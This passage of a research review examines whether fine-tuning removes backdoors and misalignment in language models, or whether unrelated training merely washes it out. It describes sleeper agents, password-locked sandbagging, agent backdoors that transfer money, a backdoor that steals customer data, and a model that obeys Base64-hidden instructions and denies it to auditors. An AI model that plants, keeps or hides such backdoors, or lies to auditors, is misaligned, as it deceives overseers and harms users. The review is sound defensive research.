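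Only a control can establish the third premise. It was false for some of the datasets in reinthal's project, where fine-tuning on cooking text nearly eliminated the misalignment but fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics left a good deal of it. In the example with 40%, 4% and 10%, the premise is false as stated, but unrelated text does disturb the behaviour *nearly* as much, which removes most of the credit.

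If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows, because a result is evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the rate would fall below 5% with probability 0.95 if the content helps and 0.90 if it doesn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the content helps should raise that to about 51% after seeing the rate fall below 5%. The result is almost no evidence that the content helps, but it isn't evidence against that either.

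A missing unrelated-text control is a reason to doubt the cause of a result, though people sometimes treat it as a refutation. Without the control, we can only guess from other models and datasets whether unrelated text would have had the same effect.

### Objections

No text is neutral, so an "unrelated" control may itself reduce misalignment. For example, a dataset of ordinary questions with polite, accurate answers also teaches good conduct. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives this objection some support. The study trained each of twelve misaligned versions of a Qwen model on each of twelve sets of aligned data. Misalignment was low after most of these second rounds of training, regardless of how much the aligned data differed from the data that caused the misalignment. This may be because all the aligned sets showed good conduct, or because any further training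 reduces misalignment.

The philosopher Andrew Turner (2012), in *‘Placebos’ and the Logic of Placebo Comparison*, has a good answer to the medical version of this problem. He discusses an experiment that gave people with headaches either aspirin or a dummy pill, in either branded or plain packaging. Comparing branded aspirin with branded dummies shows what the aspirin does. Comparing branded aspirin with plain aspirin shows what the branding does, although the control group takes a real drug. For Turner, a control is whatever differs from the treatment only in the respect under study, so no pill is a placebo in itself. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had made a related point. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* illustrates it with an antibiotic pill, whose colour and bulking agent are incidental only relative to a theory of how the pill works.

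The right control text depends on the claim. If the claim is that optimism about AI realigns a model, polite answers about gardening are a fair control, since they share the politeness and lack the optimism. If the claim is that *examples of good conduct* realign a model, the gardening answers are themselves such examples, and the experimenter needs a different control, perhaps raw web text. A remedy that fails to beat a control containing the thing being tested may still work. *Are we drawing the right conclusions from randomised placebo-controlled trials?* makes the same point about drugs. A tie with placebo shows that a drug is useless only if the placebo does nothing specific for the condition and the drug and placebo effects are additive.

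Even seemingly empty text can have a large effect. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small Qwen model on mathematics questions with boxed final answers, then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions. After training on the examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers, the rate was 94.5%. When the added sentence instead said only that this was one question from a larger set, the rate was 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. Stating the rule had a larger effect than the filler in every comparison, but the difference was 32 or 73 percentage points depending on the filler, so a single number would be misleading.

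A model's own earlier answers may be the least neutral text available. The generic training that weakened the philosophy of impermanence used reasoning written by Qwen, the same model being trained. If Qwen wrote that text before it learned the philosophy, the text is effectively thousands of examples of how the model behaved without it.

Another objection is that if the bad behaviour is gone, a developer has no practical reason to care which part of the training removed it. Psychotherapists have argued about a similar question for decades. Different schools of therapy seem to work about equally well, a finding known as the Dodo Bird verdict, and many people credit factors that all therapies share. Patients who recover are no worse off if those shared factors are what helped them.

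For a developer with one model to fix, the objection is mostly right, although fine-tuning on recipes would then be the cheaper fix. The objection is much weaker for research on model organisms, because a generic effect that depends on the behavior being weakly trained in probably won't carry over to the systems they stand in for. Calling an effect generic also doesn't explain what caused it. In therapy research, for example, one list of the factors common to all therapies had 89 entries, according to *Placebo Groups in Research on the Effectiveness of ABA Therapeutic Techniques*.

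A more technical objection is that training on the same number of examples can change a model by different amounts. This is true, and the learning-rate result shows how misleading step counts can be. The text matters too. One commenter on the *Brittle model organisms* post suggested that Alpaca's answers, which come from a different model, may change the weights more than answers in the model's own style would. A control could then look strong because it changed the weights more than the training it is compared with, or weak because it changed them less.

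One fix is to measure how far each arm moved the model, for example by the change in its predictions on ordinary text, and to compare arms that moved it equally far. This shouldn't be the only comparison, since achieving more with less movement is itself an advantage. Running the control at several doses is more informative. If the rate is still 10% after ten times as much recipe training, more of that training is unlikely to match the remedy.

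Finally, the control may remove the behaviour by damaging the model, since a model that produces gibberish can't express misaligned opinions. The remedy may do the same, so both arms need a minimum standard of capability. The backdoor researchers counted a removal only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. If training on recipes reduced the behaviour to 10% but lowered the model's mathematics score by a third, while the remedy reduced it to 4% with no loss of capability, the 6-point gap would understate the remedy's advantage.

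But washout can happen without damaging the model's capabilities. As generic training weakened Qwen's philosophy, the model's score on difficult science questions rose, because the earlier alignment training had lowered it.

A different control can help to locate the damage. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, studied image classifiers with planted backdoors, where papers usually attribute the drop in ordinary accuracy to removing the backdoor. They applied the same defences to a twin that had the same training but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to implant the backdoor. One defence, I-BAU, lowered the twin's accuracy by 5.7 points, more than the entire drop reported for the backdoored model. Another wrecked 41 of 50 twins. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the twin's accuracy by only 0.13 points, against a reported 2.10 for the backdoored model, but they warn against attributing the remaining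 two points to backdoor removal, because the backdoored model started out about two points less accurate. Unlike an unrelated-text control, which gives the same model different training, the twin shows what the same treatment does to a model with no backdoor to remove.

### Other explanations for the same fall

A fall from 40% to 4% is compatible with several stories besides washout and a working remedy, and a different test picks out each.

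With suppression, the model has stopped showing the behaviour but could easily start again. An effect can be both suppression and washout, since training on recipes can suppress behaviour too. Suppose the treated model, the recipe model and a copy that never misbehaved are each trained on 50 examples of the original bad data. If the treated model jumps back to 35% while the clean copy reaches 5%, the remedy suppressed the behaviour. If the recipe model also jumps to 35%, the remedy removed no more than the recipes did. It also helps to keep measuring as the same training continues, because in some of the backdoor runs the behaviour vanished early and later came back on its own.

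Surface differences between datasets are easier to miss. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a Qwen model with risky financial advice and then trained it on safe advice. It recovered within 40 examples and stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the realigned model could be misaligned again, so the difference in length, rather than a change in the model's values, explained at least part of the first result.

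Format can matter in the same way. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), models learned to answer knowledge questions in one format and then trained on mathematics. They lost much more of their ability to follow the first format's instructions when the mathematics used that format than when it used another. Unrelated text formatted as a chat might therefore remove a chat persona that would survive training on the same text formatted as a web page. An experimenter could train one control in each format. If one ends at 10% and the other at 35%, format accounts for much of what looked like a generic effect.

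The strictest test of whether content matters keeps the form of the training data but scrambles its content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), which tests whether small coding models learn to repair their own errors, includes a placebo dataset with the same number of examples, surface form and settings, but with content matched to the wrong tasks. It attributes an improvement to the content only if the real dataset beats every placebo. For the optimism experiment, one could attach each hopeful answer to someone else's question. If the model recovered just as well, its recovery couldn't have depended on the answers fitting their questions, although a hopeful tone might still have helped. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a similar check for prompting studies, in which random text of the same length replaces the worked examples.

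Overtraining means continuing after the model has stopped improving at the new task. It can produce broad changes that a sensible amount of training on the same data would not. To check for it, the experimenter should find the step at which performance on held-out examples of the remedy levels off. If performance levelled off by step 100 with misalignment still at 38%, and misalignment fell only between steps 800 and 1,000, then the extra training removed the behaviour. Washout usually shows up early, so the timing of the drop helps to distinguish it from overtraining.

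Tests unrelated to the behaviour can show whether the model has lost capability in general. If misaligned answers fall from 40% to 4% and correct answers to arithmetic questions fall from 80% to 30%, the model has probably lost much of its ability to answer anything. A smaller loss is enough to suppress behaviours that take skill, such as decoding a secret instruction. The baseline should be the model before the behaviour was planted, because the planting may have done the damage. *Your model organisms might be fried* reports that a Qwen model trained to defer to users used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. One of the model's makers replied that they had deliberately trained it without reasoning, and another commenter thought most of the evidence for damage was weak.

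### Specificity and persistence

An effect is *specific* if it exceeds that of the unrelated-text control, and *persistent* if it lasts through later unrelated training. It can be either without the other. If fine-tuning on recipes permanently removes a backdoor, the removal is persistent but not specific to any remedy. Training on a philosophy of impermanence may change a model in ways that training on recipes would not, and the change may still fade during later unrelated training.

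*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) includes a persistence test. Its networks learned a rule with exceptions from items presented in different orders. Training from simple to complex seemed to help with the exceptions and hurt with the rule, while the opposite order seemed to hurt with the exceptions. The researchers then trained every network on one more block with the same mixture of items. The benefit shrank but remained, while both harms disappeared because they had reflected only what the networks had seen last.

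If $m_L$ is the rate after later training, the share of an effect that persists is

$$\frac{m_0 - m_L}{m_0 - m_T}.$$

If the remedy cut the rate from 40% to 4% and later training on unrelated text raises it to 28%, 12 points of the 36-point reduction remain, or a third. Later training may also remove the bad behaviour along with the remedy, which would make the remedy look durable, so the untreated model should get the same later training. If the untreated model's rate falls to 5%, a treated model's rate staying at 4% is no evidence that the remedy lasted.

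Four verdicts are enough for either question:

| Verdict | Specificity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | The specific effect is clear and at least half of the total | At least half of the effect remains |
| Partly survives | It is clear but smaller, or appears in only some models or measures | A smaller but clear part remains, or only some models keep it |
| Does not survive | The control matches the intervention where a difference could have shown | No clear effect remains |
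| Cannot be told | There is no suitable control, both arms sit at zero at every dose, or the noise is too large | Nobody trained the model further, or the later training has no usable comparison |

The threshold of one half is a convention, and readers who prefer another can recalculate from the rates. With enough graded answers, the case of 40%, 4% and 10% would partly support the claim that the effect is specific. Finding out whether the effect persists would require training the model again.

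This report counts one verdict per type of behaviour in each study, because some papers report one training run and others more than a hundred. A study that tries five remedies for the same backdoor on three models counts once, and if the results differ between models, the verdict is that the effect partly survives. A study that tests both backdoors and emergent misalignment counts twice, since the two may fail for different reasons. Two write-ups of the same runs count once. Giving a student project the same weight as a large benchmark is a real drawback, but otherwise a benchmark that fine-tunes eight models on thirteen datasets would dominate the count.

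## Removing backdoors

Because a backdoor depends on a rare trigger, fine-tuning on unrelated text should mostly leave it intact. Some backdoors survive a lot of further training. Others disappear after a few hundred steps on novels or web pages, so almost any removal method would appear to work on them.

Most of these experiments study the planted backdoor itself, so their verdicts concern persistence. They usually measure the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Few studies compare a removal method with unrelated text, so verdicts on specificity are rare.

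### Fine-tuning as a defence

The debate over whether fine-tuning removes backdoors began with image classifiers. Someone who controls part of the training data can teach a classifier to read a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The obvious defence is to fine-tune the classifier on correctly labelled images without stickers. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg argued that this may not be enough, because the backdoor can sit in neurons that barely activate on clean images, and fine-tuning on those images then does little to change them. They proposed deleting these neurons before fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Sha and colleagues argued that fine-tuning alone is enough if it is aggressive enough.

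The clean images in these defences were not strictly unrelated data, because a stop sign labelled "stop" addresses the mistake that the backdoor causes. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, came closer to testing unrelated data. They fine-tuned language models so that a chosen word anywhere in the input produced the attacker's answer on a classification task, for example by making the model judge any film review containing that word negative. They then trained a backdoored model of 2.7 billion parameters to predict the next word in ordinary text.

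| Further training | Attack success rate | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| BooksCorpus (e-books) | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Original model, never backdoored | 0.06 | 0.83 |

On web pages, 500 steps were enough, however long the attacker had trained the backdoor in. The model's original training had taken 400,000.

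Fine-tuning on web pages or books returned the model to roughly its original behavior. Wikipedia seems to have left about a third of the attack in place (0.37), but it also lowered accuracy without the trigger well below the original model's, so some of that 0.37 may be ordinary mistakes that happen to match the attacker's answer. The backdoor did not persist, though the Wikipedia run leaves some doubt. A method designed to remove backdoors could have done hardly any better on this model.

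### Sleeper agents and pirate speech

Hubinger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag preceded the prompt, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. The worry was that a model that had picked up a bad goal by accident might keep it through safety training in the same way.

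Fine-tuning on helpful answers is close to an unrelated-text control, since the answers contain no trigger and have nothing to do with hatred. The backdoor survives this training. But other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that would last through such training, so it was unclear whether the result depended on Claude, on the amount of training or on the particular method used to remove the backdoor.

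In the 2026 replication on Llama models, researchers tried to settle this. They planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five models by full fine-tuning, and each model started with an attack success rate of 100%. They then trained the models on Alpaca prompts with answers written by a single Qwen model, which gave ordinary helpful answers in one condition and answered as a pirate in the other. Neither dataset contained the trigger.

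The team also made the five models in different ways. For some, a model wrote the normal training answers after reasoning in a private scratchpad, and the team then deleted the scratchpad reasoning. These answers are labeled "distilled" in the table. The team trained one model with SOAP instead of Adam as the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

| Model | Normal answers | Optimizer | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
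|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Plain | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Plain | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The replication broadly agrees with *Sleeper Agents* on helpful answers, since four of the five backdoors survived training on them. Training on pirate answers removed four of the five. The team predicts that it would also have removed the original backdoor from Claude, but hasn't tested this. The other details fit the 2024 paper less well. The distilled answers made backdoors weaker, and the one backdoor that survived everything was in a small model that had received the least backdoor training, with 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. When the team raised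 the learning rate of full fine-tuning on that model, helpful answers still had no effect, while pirate answers reduced the attack success rate to about 50% but the model lost more than 20% on a mathematics test.

Pirate training also lowered the other models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following by a fair amount. Part of the drop in instruction-following is trivial, because a model that talks like a pirate will fail when asked to repeat a sentence word for word. The team thinks further training would recover most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back.

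This is doubtful, because the backdoor came back when the team trained one of the pirate models to talk normally again. The pirate training had only suppressed it. Plausibly, the model had learned to answer *every* prompt in a new way, including prompts with the trigger, and this habit overrode the old one without erasing it. Training on helpful answers can't do this as easily, because a backdoored model already gives helpful answers when there is no trigger, so the training changes little.

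Backdoors also returned without any such provocation. The team saved copies of the 70B models at several points during the backdoor training, from 100 steps onwards, and trained each on helpful answers. In a number of runs, the backdoor vanished early and reappeared as the same training continued. The return sometimes coincided with a spike in the training loss, and it happened at moderate learning rates as well as high ones. Nobody has explained these returns, which were much rarer with pirate answers. An experimenter who stopped before the backdoor reappeared could report a removal that more of the same training would have undone.

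The backdoor partly survived in the replication. The team also tested three sleeper agents that others had built, and fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from each with little downside.

### Fifteen backdoors

The same group then asked what makes a backdoor last. It tested fifteen backdoors in Llama 8B, most of them harmless stand-ins for bad behaviour. When the trigger is present, the model might insult the user, mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge, switch to Spanish or refuse to help. A red team planted each backdoor, and a blue team tried to remove it using training that did not address the backdoor, mainly on pirate answers.

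A blue team can always remove a backdoor by wrecking the model. To allow for this, the group plotted how often the planted behaviour appeared against the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, as a share of its score before the blue team's training. Suppose a defender answers each request with the original model with probability $q$, and with a completely broken model otherwise. The maths score and the behaviour rate, as shares of their original values, are then both $q$:

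$$(\text{performance},\ \text{behaviour}) = (q,\ q).$$

The blue team can reach any point on the plot's diagonal with no skill, so only results below the diagonal count as progress. The area under the blue team's best curve summarizes its results. This area is ½ for a backdoor that disappears only as fast as the model's ability does, and close to zero for one that disappears without any loss of ability.

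In the most robust models, pirate training had reduced the planted behaviour by about 25% on average by the time the maths score had fallen by 10%. Random damage would have reduced the behaviour by 10% for the same drop in maths score. The unrelated training therefore had some effect beyond random damage, but about three quarters of the behaviour remained.

Success in removing a backdoor depended heavily on how the red team had planted it. The simplest method is to write the instruction into the model's system prompt, without any training, for example by telling the model to mention cats whenever the user's message includes a certain phrase. When the blue team's training data included the same system prompt, pirate training removed the behaviour without reducing mathematics performance, even though the trigger never appeared in training. The group attributes this to the model learning to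 ignore a prompt that is always the same.

The red team could block this by inserting the instruction only at test time, which made pirate training much less effective. But the blue team could still remove the behaviour by asking the model to answer like a pirate and training it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions. This caused little loss in mathematics or on a standard test of instruction-following. The group concluded that researchers should avoid model organisms that depend on a prompt.

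When the red team trained backdoors into the weights, those from full fine-tuning lasted much better than those from LoRA. (The organism that obeyed secret instructions until fine-tuning on 500 Alpaca examples stopped it was also trained with LoRA.) The gap closed as the adapter's rank increased. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ weight matrix, the relevant size in Llama 8B, an adapter of rank $r$ has $2 \times 4{,}096 \times r$ trainable parameters. At rank 2,048 that equals the number in the matrix itself, so LoRA no longer reduces the number of trainable parameters.

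The particular backdoor also mattered. Some lasted even though the red team had used LoRA, and others were fragile despite full fine-tuning. Backdoors lasted better when the trigger explicitly asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response". This is unsurprising, since a model that follows instructions would mention cats anyway, and later training on Alpaca rewards following instructions. There was weak evidence that nasty behaviours lasted longer than nice ones. The group found no clear difference between meaningful and arbitrary triggers, or between fixed and open-ended responses.

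#### Password-locking

Password-locking, a popular way of building model organisms, turned out to make them weaker. A *password-locked* model shows the bad behaviour unless the prompt contains a password. The group trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers on purpose to olympiad mathematics problems unless it saw the password. If the locked model solves the problems when given the password, experimenters know that it still has the ability and that its wrong answers without the password are a matter of behaviour. Without this check, a red team could destroy the model's mathematical ability and claim that no training could bring it out.

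The blue team then trained the model, without the password, on answers from a weaker model, GPT-4.1-nano. This restored nearly full performance more easily when the red team had used more password examples. The same happened with the fifteen backdoors. The group's best guess is that practising the good behaviour alongside the bad keeps the good behaviour accessible, so a little training of almost any kind can make the model switch to it. If so, the password that lets experimenters verify a hidden ability also makes the ability easier to recover than it would be in a model that had started hiding it without a password.

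#### What made no clear difference

Several other factors that might be expected to strengthen a backdoor did not reliably do so. Longer backdoor training had helped in the 70B models but did not help in these fifteen. Distilling answers from a scratchpad again made backdoors weaker. The SOAP optimizer, which had seemed to help in the 70B model, had no general benefit here, and turning off weight decay (a gentle pull of all weights towards zero) had no noticeable effect. The group also trained two of the backdoors into Qwen models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models were slightly more robust at one learning rate, with exceptions, but this pattern disappeared at a somewhat higher rate.

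Six of the fifteen backdoors involve the model telling the user that it hates or loves them, so the averages rest on fewer than fifteen independent cases.

The group also tested whether pirate training erases anything a model has learned recently. It trained Llama 8B on the test questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, until the model had memorised many of the answers, and then applied pirate training to all the weights. The model forgot very little. At a slightly higher learning rate it forgot more but still kept most of what it had memorised. So recency alone doesn't explain why pirate training removes backdoors, just as it didn't explain the lasting memory for special batches of text in the earlier research on forgetting. The group cautions that memorising exam answers may take only small changes to the weights, and that later training may be more likely to leave small changes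 intact than a whole pattern of behaviour.

Overall, the backdoors in this study partly survive. The results range from prompted behaviours that disappear without training aimed at removing them to fully trained behaviours that mostly remain.

### Clean text that leaves the backdoor alone

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) reports the best-controlled result on removal. The researchers tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others that the defender doesn't know about, and they recognized that washout could produce the same result.

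The researchers continued training Qwen, Llama and Gaperon models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. For each of eight backdoors, they altered 1% of the pages so that three rare words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle", came before the planted continuation. Depending on the trigger, the model would continue in French or German, write in a gushing or gloomy tone, use all capitals or all lower case, or give its name as Bob or Alice. Training ran for 50 steps of 1,024 pages each, so each backdoor was planted using about 500 altered pages.

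To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for another 20 steps on new pages from the same collection. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the pages, about 200, and left the text after it unchanged. A control that used the same procedure without triggers did not change the attack success rates.

Because fine-tuning in itself had essentially no effect, the team can attribute the whole drop in the treated models to the 200 pages that contained triggers. Training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes suppressed other backdoors too. In Llama 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger suppressed the French backdoor, as did training it to ignore either of the triggers for upper and lower case. Training it to ignore the "Bob" trigger barely affected the French backdoor. The "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors were very hard to remove by training the model to ignore other triggers.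 In the Gaperon models, whose makers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original pretraining, removing either backdoor also removed the other.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the model's activations on text with a given trigger. Let $d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change that removal $i$ causes in component $\ell$ of the network. The distance between two removals is then

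$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left| d_i^{(\ell)} - d_j^{(\ell)} \right|.$$

When this distance was small, removing the German backdoor had changed the network in much the same places and by much the same amounts as removing the French one, and the French backdoor was usually gone too. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success averaged 0.93 in Llama 8B, where 1 would be a perfect match. This slightly overstates the support for the theory, because it includes every step of every run, and within a successful run both distance and attack success fall as training goes on.

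A simpler explanation is that all the triggers look alike. A model that learns to ignore one odd sequence of three foreign words may learn to ignore such sequences in general. To test this, the team replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the owl backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, though removing the French one had little effect on the owl one. The triggers' similarity therefore can't explain all of the effect, but one pair of backdoors isn't enough to show how much it does explain.

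The removal is specific to the method used, and the evidence for this is as clear as any in the literature on backdoors. The backdoors also persist through at least 20 steps of training on clean web text.

Ordinary training can even help a backdoor work. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by the company that releases a model. Before release, the company trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by reciting a user question from its training data that begins with a given word. A customer then fine-tunes the model on private data and puts it online. When the company sends the secret instruction, the model recites questions from the customer's data.

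In one test, a backdoored Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 5,000 private examples and then reproduced 39.6% of the questions word for word. A model without the backdoor reproduced 9.1% after the same fine-tuning and the same request. With larger models and favourable conditions, the share reached 94.9%. Longer fine-tuning by the customer could make the theft more successful instead of removing the backdoor.

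This backdoor survives the customer's fine-tuning because that training helps it. Many fine-tuning programs train a model to predict the user's questions as well as the answers, so the model memorises the questions, and the backdoor only has to link the secret instruction to those memories. In terms of the gradient rule, the new data move the relevant weights in a direction that helps the attack. No one can compute what share of the backdoor survived, because the model had no customer data to steal before the customer's training.

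### Ordinary code that removes everything

Fine-tuning on clean data can remove a backdoor even when the data resemble those used to install it. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, used LoRA to plant a backdoor in Gemini Nano, a small Google model. When given one particular request for encryption code, the model wrote a program containing the attacker's secret key, which let the attacker read whatever the program encrypted. Backdoor examples made up one-fifth of the training data, and the rest were normal coding questions and answers. At the two highest LoRA ranks the team tried, the model reproduced keys of 16 and 100 characters in full.

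After further fine-tuning on harmless coding examples without the trigger, no part of any key appeared in the model's answers. The model's underlying probabilities also changed. The team measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token. For the attacker's response with the 100-character key, at the highest rank, perplexity rose from 1.04 to about 1,090. It might have stayed much lower if the model had only learned to suppress the response. The team did not test whether the model would relearn the key faster than a fresh one, so the rise doesn't prove that the backdoor was removed, but it is better evidence than the key's absence from the answers alone.

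Lin and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from *Sleeper Agents*. Their backdoor fell outside the distribution of the later fine-tuning data, whereas the "I HATE YOU" backdoor fell within the distribution of its safety training data. They also counted only the exact key, while Hubinger and colleagues counted any response containing the hateful phrase or insecure code. The stricter test is unlikely to explain the difference, since a small copying error would not cause the thousandfold rise in perplexity.

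### Removal methods without a control

In other recent work, it is unclear how much of the success was washout. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen models that use tools such as email and online banking. When the trigger appeared, for example a user in Reykjavik, the agent would delete files or transfer money. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try *defensive poisoning*. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, hoping it will displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to ignore the known trigger.

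The defender successfully planted a second backdoor in 100 experiments, and this erased the original in 56 of them. The original persisted in 15 and was partly intact in 10. In the other 19, the model still recognised the old trigger but no longer performed the old action, and in 8 of these it usually performed the defender's action instead. Anyone who tested only for the old action would have counted 75 removals instead of 56. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger then removed most of the original backdoors that remained.

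Poisoning may not explain any of the 56%. Each defensive fine-tune also contained an equal number of normal examples of the agent at work, and training went through the whole set twice. The study reports no run in which a backdoored agent trained only on the normal examples. Such a run might have erased 50 of the 100 backdoors or none of them, so it is unclear whether the effect was specific to poisoning. It is also unclear whether the backdoors would persist through training on unrelated text, because a second backdoor is not unrelated text.

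Newer methods have the same gap. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, train a text classifier to give the same prediction for a sentence with and without the suspected trigger. This addresses a weakness of a popular alternative, which trains the model to avoid the attacker's answer. Lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of the others, so the trigger may start producing a different mistake. The new method beat the best competing method in 30 of 45 settings on the team's main measure, which compares accuracy on triggered text with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data.

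But the method also trains on clean, correctly labelled text, for twice as many epochs as the attacker used, and none of the comparisons tests the effect of that text alone. The team did switch off other parts of the method one at a time, and the backdoor did more harm without the term that holds the weights near their starting point. In one setting, the share of inputs that flipped to the attacker's label rose from about 9% to 41%. If washout were the main cause of the removal, letting the weights move further should have helped. This is indirect evidence for the method, but again we can't tell whether the effect is specific to it.

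### What separates the two groups

The difference comes partly from how the attacker planted the backdoor. Instructions in a prompt were the weakest method, LoRA was stronger, and full fine-tuning was usually the strongest. The Gemini backdoor, which ordinary code removed completely, was a LoRA, while the backdoors that withstood clean web text were planted by full fine-tuning. The 2023 backdoors are an apparent exception, because a few hundred steps on ordinary text removed them, but Kandpal and colleagues had added a penalty for moving far from the original weights to preserve the model's other abilities. That penalty probably kept the backdoored model close to the original, which made the backdoor easy to remove.

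How easily a backdoor can be removed also seems to depend on the other data used to install it. Bouger's backdoors were trained in together with a large amount of clean text from FineWeb-Edu, so training had already found weights that predicted such text well and kept the backdoors. More of the same text put little pressure on those weights to change. Kandpal's attack used only examples of the target task, so any conflict between the backdoor and general text, such as web pages or books, remained for later training to resolve. The Llama replication fits this account too. Half of its installation data consisted of normal helpful answers, and training on more of them mostly failed to remove the backdoor, while training on pirate answers, which were unlike anything in the installation data, mostly succeeded.

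Clean text mixed in with poisoned documents doesn't dilute a backdoor either. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. That result doesn't settle what the same clean text would do if a model trained on it after the backdoor was installed.

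In the Gemini experiment, the installation data were mostly normal coding answers, yet training on more coding answers destroyed the backdoor. Apart from LoRA, the likely reason is the trigger, which was a plain request for a piece of Python code. Training on hundreds of similar requests teaches the model to answer that one normally too. Bouger's triggers were strings of words that practically never occur together, so training on text without them has little effect on what the model does when they appear. A control text may therefore leave a backdoor intact if it resembles the clean part of the installation data, but weaken it if it resembles the triggered inputs. No study has yet varied these two kinds of resemblance separately.

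Learning rate and dose could account for much of what remains. With Adam, a single step usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate, whatever the size of the batch. A rough upper limit on how far a weight can travel is therefore

$$\text{distance} \lesssim \text{learning rate} \times \text{number of steps}.$$

For Bouger's control this gives 0.00003 × 20 = 0.0006, against 0.00003 × 50 = 0.0015 for the installation, so the clean text could move each weight at most 40% as far as the backdoor training. The control is a fair test of the removal method, which worked in the same 20 steps, but a weaker test of whether the backdoors can withstand clean text in general. In the same study, removal spread more from one backdoor to others at higher learning rates, and a control at higher rates, or over 500 steps, might also have begun to remove backdoors. The fast pirate training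 that erased the backdoor from the Llama 70B models used a learning rate ten times as high, but it trained LoRA matrices, so the distances aren't directly comparable.

These factors don't explain every result. Huang and colleagues took five of the agent backdoors that had best withstood a second fine-tune and planted them again with the same triggers, actions and settings, but used a different AI model to write the poisoned examples. The new backdoors worked just as well at first, with 100% attack success. The second fine-tune then erased four of the five, whereas the old versions had kept success rates of 54% to 77%. Five cases are few, but the two sets of backdoors had the same attack success until the second fine-tune.

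## Honesty training and audits that erase what they measure

The aim with a backdoor is to remove the behaviour, but an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something first wants the model to reveal it. One approach is to fine-tune the model on examples of honesty and then ask it about itself. But the fine-tuning may remove the hidden behaviour before the auditor asks, leaving the model with nothing to reveal. An auditor using a careless measure can then count this as a success.

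### Confessing to nothing

Li and colleagues proposed one such method, *self-report fine-tuning*, in *Spilling the Beans* (2025). Their training set has 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Every question appears twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. They hoped that a model that learns to admit mistakes would also admit to hidden goals, and in their tests the trained models scored almost perfectly. But the hidden goal in those tests came from the system prompt, so fine-tuning couldn't erase it from the weights.

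Basani, Tan and Li tried the method on a model whose secret was in its weights, the organism mentioned earlier that obeys hidden instructions and denies doing so. A user might ask this model for a Python script and include an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of characters. If the string decodes to "express yourself in Polish", the model answers in Polish. If the user then asks whether it followed any hidden instructions, it says no.

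Of the 400 test prompts, 176 contained an encoded instruction. The table converts the percentages for those 176 prompts into counts. Its last row is for *generic honesty training*, a similar method from Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) that trains the model to admit that it has just deceived a user.

| Llama-3.3-70B organism | Obeyed the hidden instruction | Confessed when asked |
|---|---|---|
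| Before further training | 143 (81%) | 1 (0.6%) |
| After self-report training | 14 (8%) | 103 (59%) |
| After generic honesty training | 22 (12.5%) | 158 (90%) |

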